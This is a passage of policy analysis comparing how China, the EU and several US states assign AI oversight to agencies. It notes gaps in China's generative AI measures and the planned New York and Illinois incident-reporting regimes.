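The Cyberspace Administration of China writes rules quickly. It published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023 and the final version three months later, whereas the incident-reporting rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is still unfinished. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the Chinese filing process.

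Those numbers are weak evidence of protection from catastrophic risks. The measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not cover a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. The tests in the standard mainly cover the content a model generates, and much less the actions an agent might take. The weaknesses that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models may not apply to the company's filed service in China, which can have extra filters. But they suggest that a compulsory security assessment can miss important security problems.

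The history of the measures offers some evidence of how involving more agencies affects the rules. The Cyberspace Administration issued the April draft alone. Six other bodies joined it for the final version, including those responsible for economic planning, science, industry and the police. The final rules were easier to follow, requiring companies to improve the accuracy of their output where the draft had required the output to be true, but they also added the exemption for models not offered to the public. The other ministries may have won these changes, or the agency may have been responding to companies' comments.

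### What the comparison can show

These governments mostly used institutions they already had. California used its disaster agency, New York its powerful financial regulator, and China its internet regulator. Their choices are therefore better evidence of what was convenient than of which design works best.

An agency's type is also a poor predictor of its powers. The Illinois agency responsible for frontier AI has "Homeland Security" in its name but will mostly receive reports and issue guidance, while the EU's digital policy department can inspect a model and have it withdrawn.

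China's speed is harder to learn from. Its regulator moves fast partly because it faces no hostile legislature, few lawsuits and no free press, and the United States could not copy that speed without also copying those conditions. The EU is politically closer to the United States, but its Commission does not face a president who can dismiss a regulator overnight.

New York and Illinois will soon provide a better test. From January 1, 2027, New York's financial regulator and Illinois's homeland security agency will receive reports from many of the same companies, under nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk and the same 72-hour deadline. If a serious incident occurs, investigators could compare how quickly each agency understood the report, whom it told and what it asked the developer to do. However, there may be only a few incidents, both agencies will keep most details confidential,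 and New York does not have to publish its first annual report until 2028.
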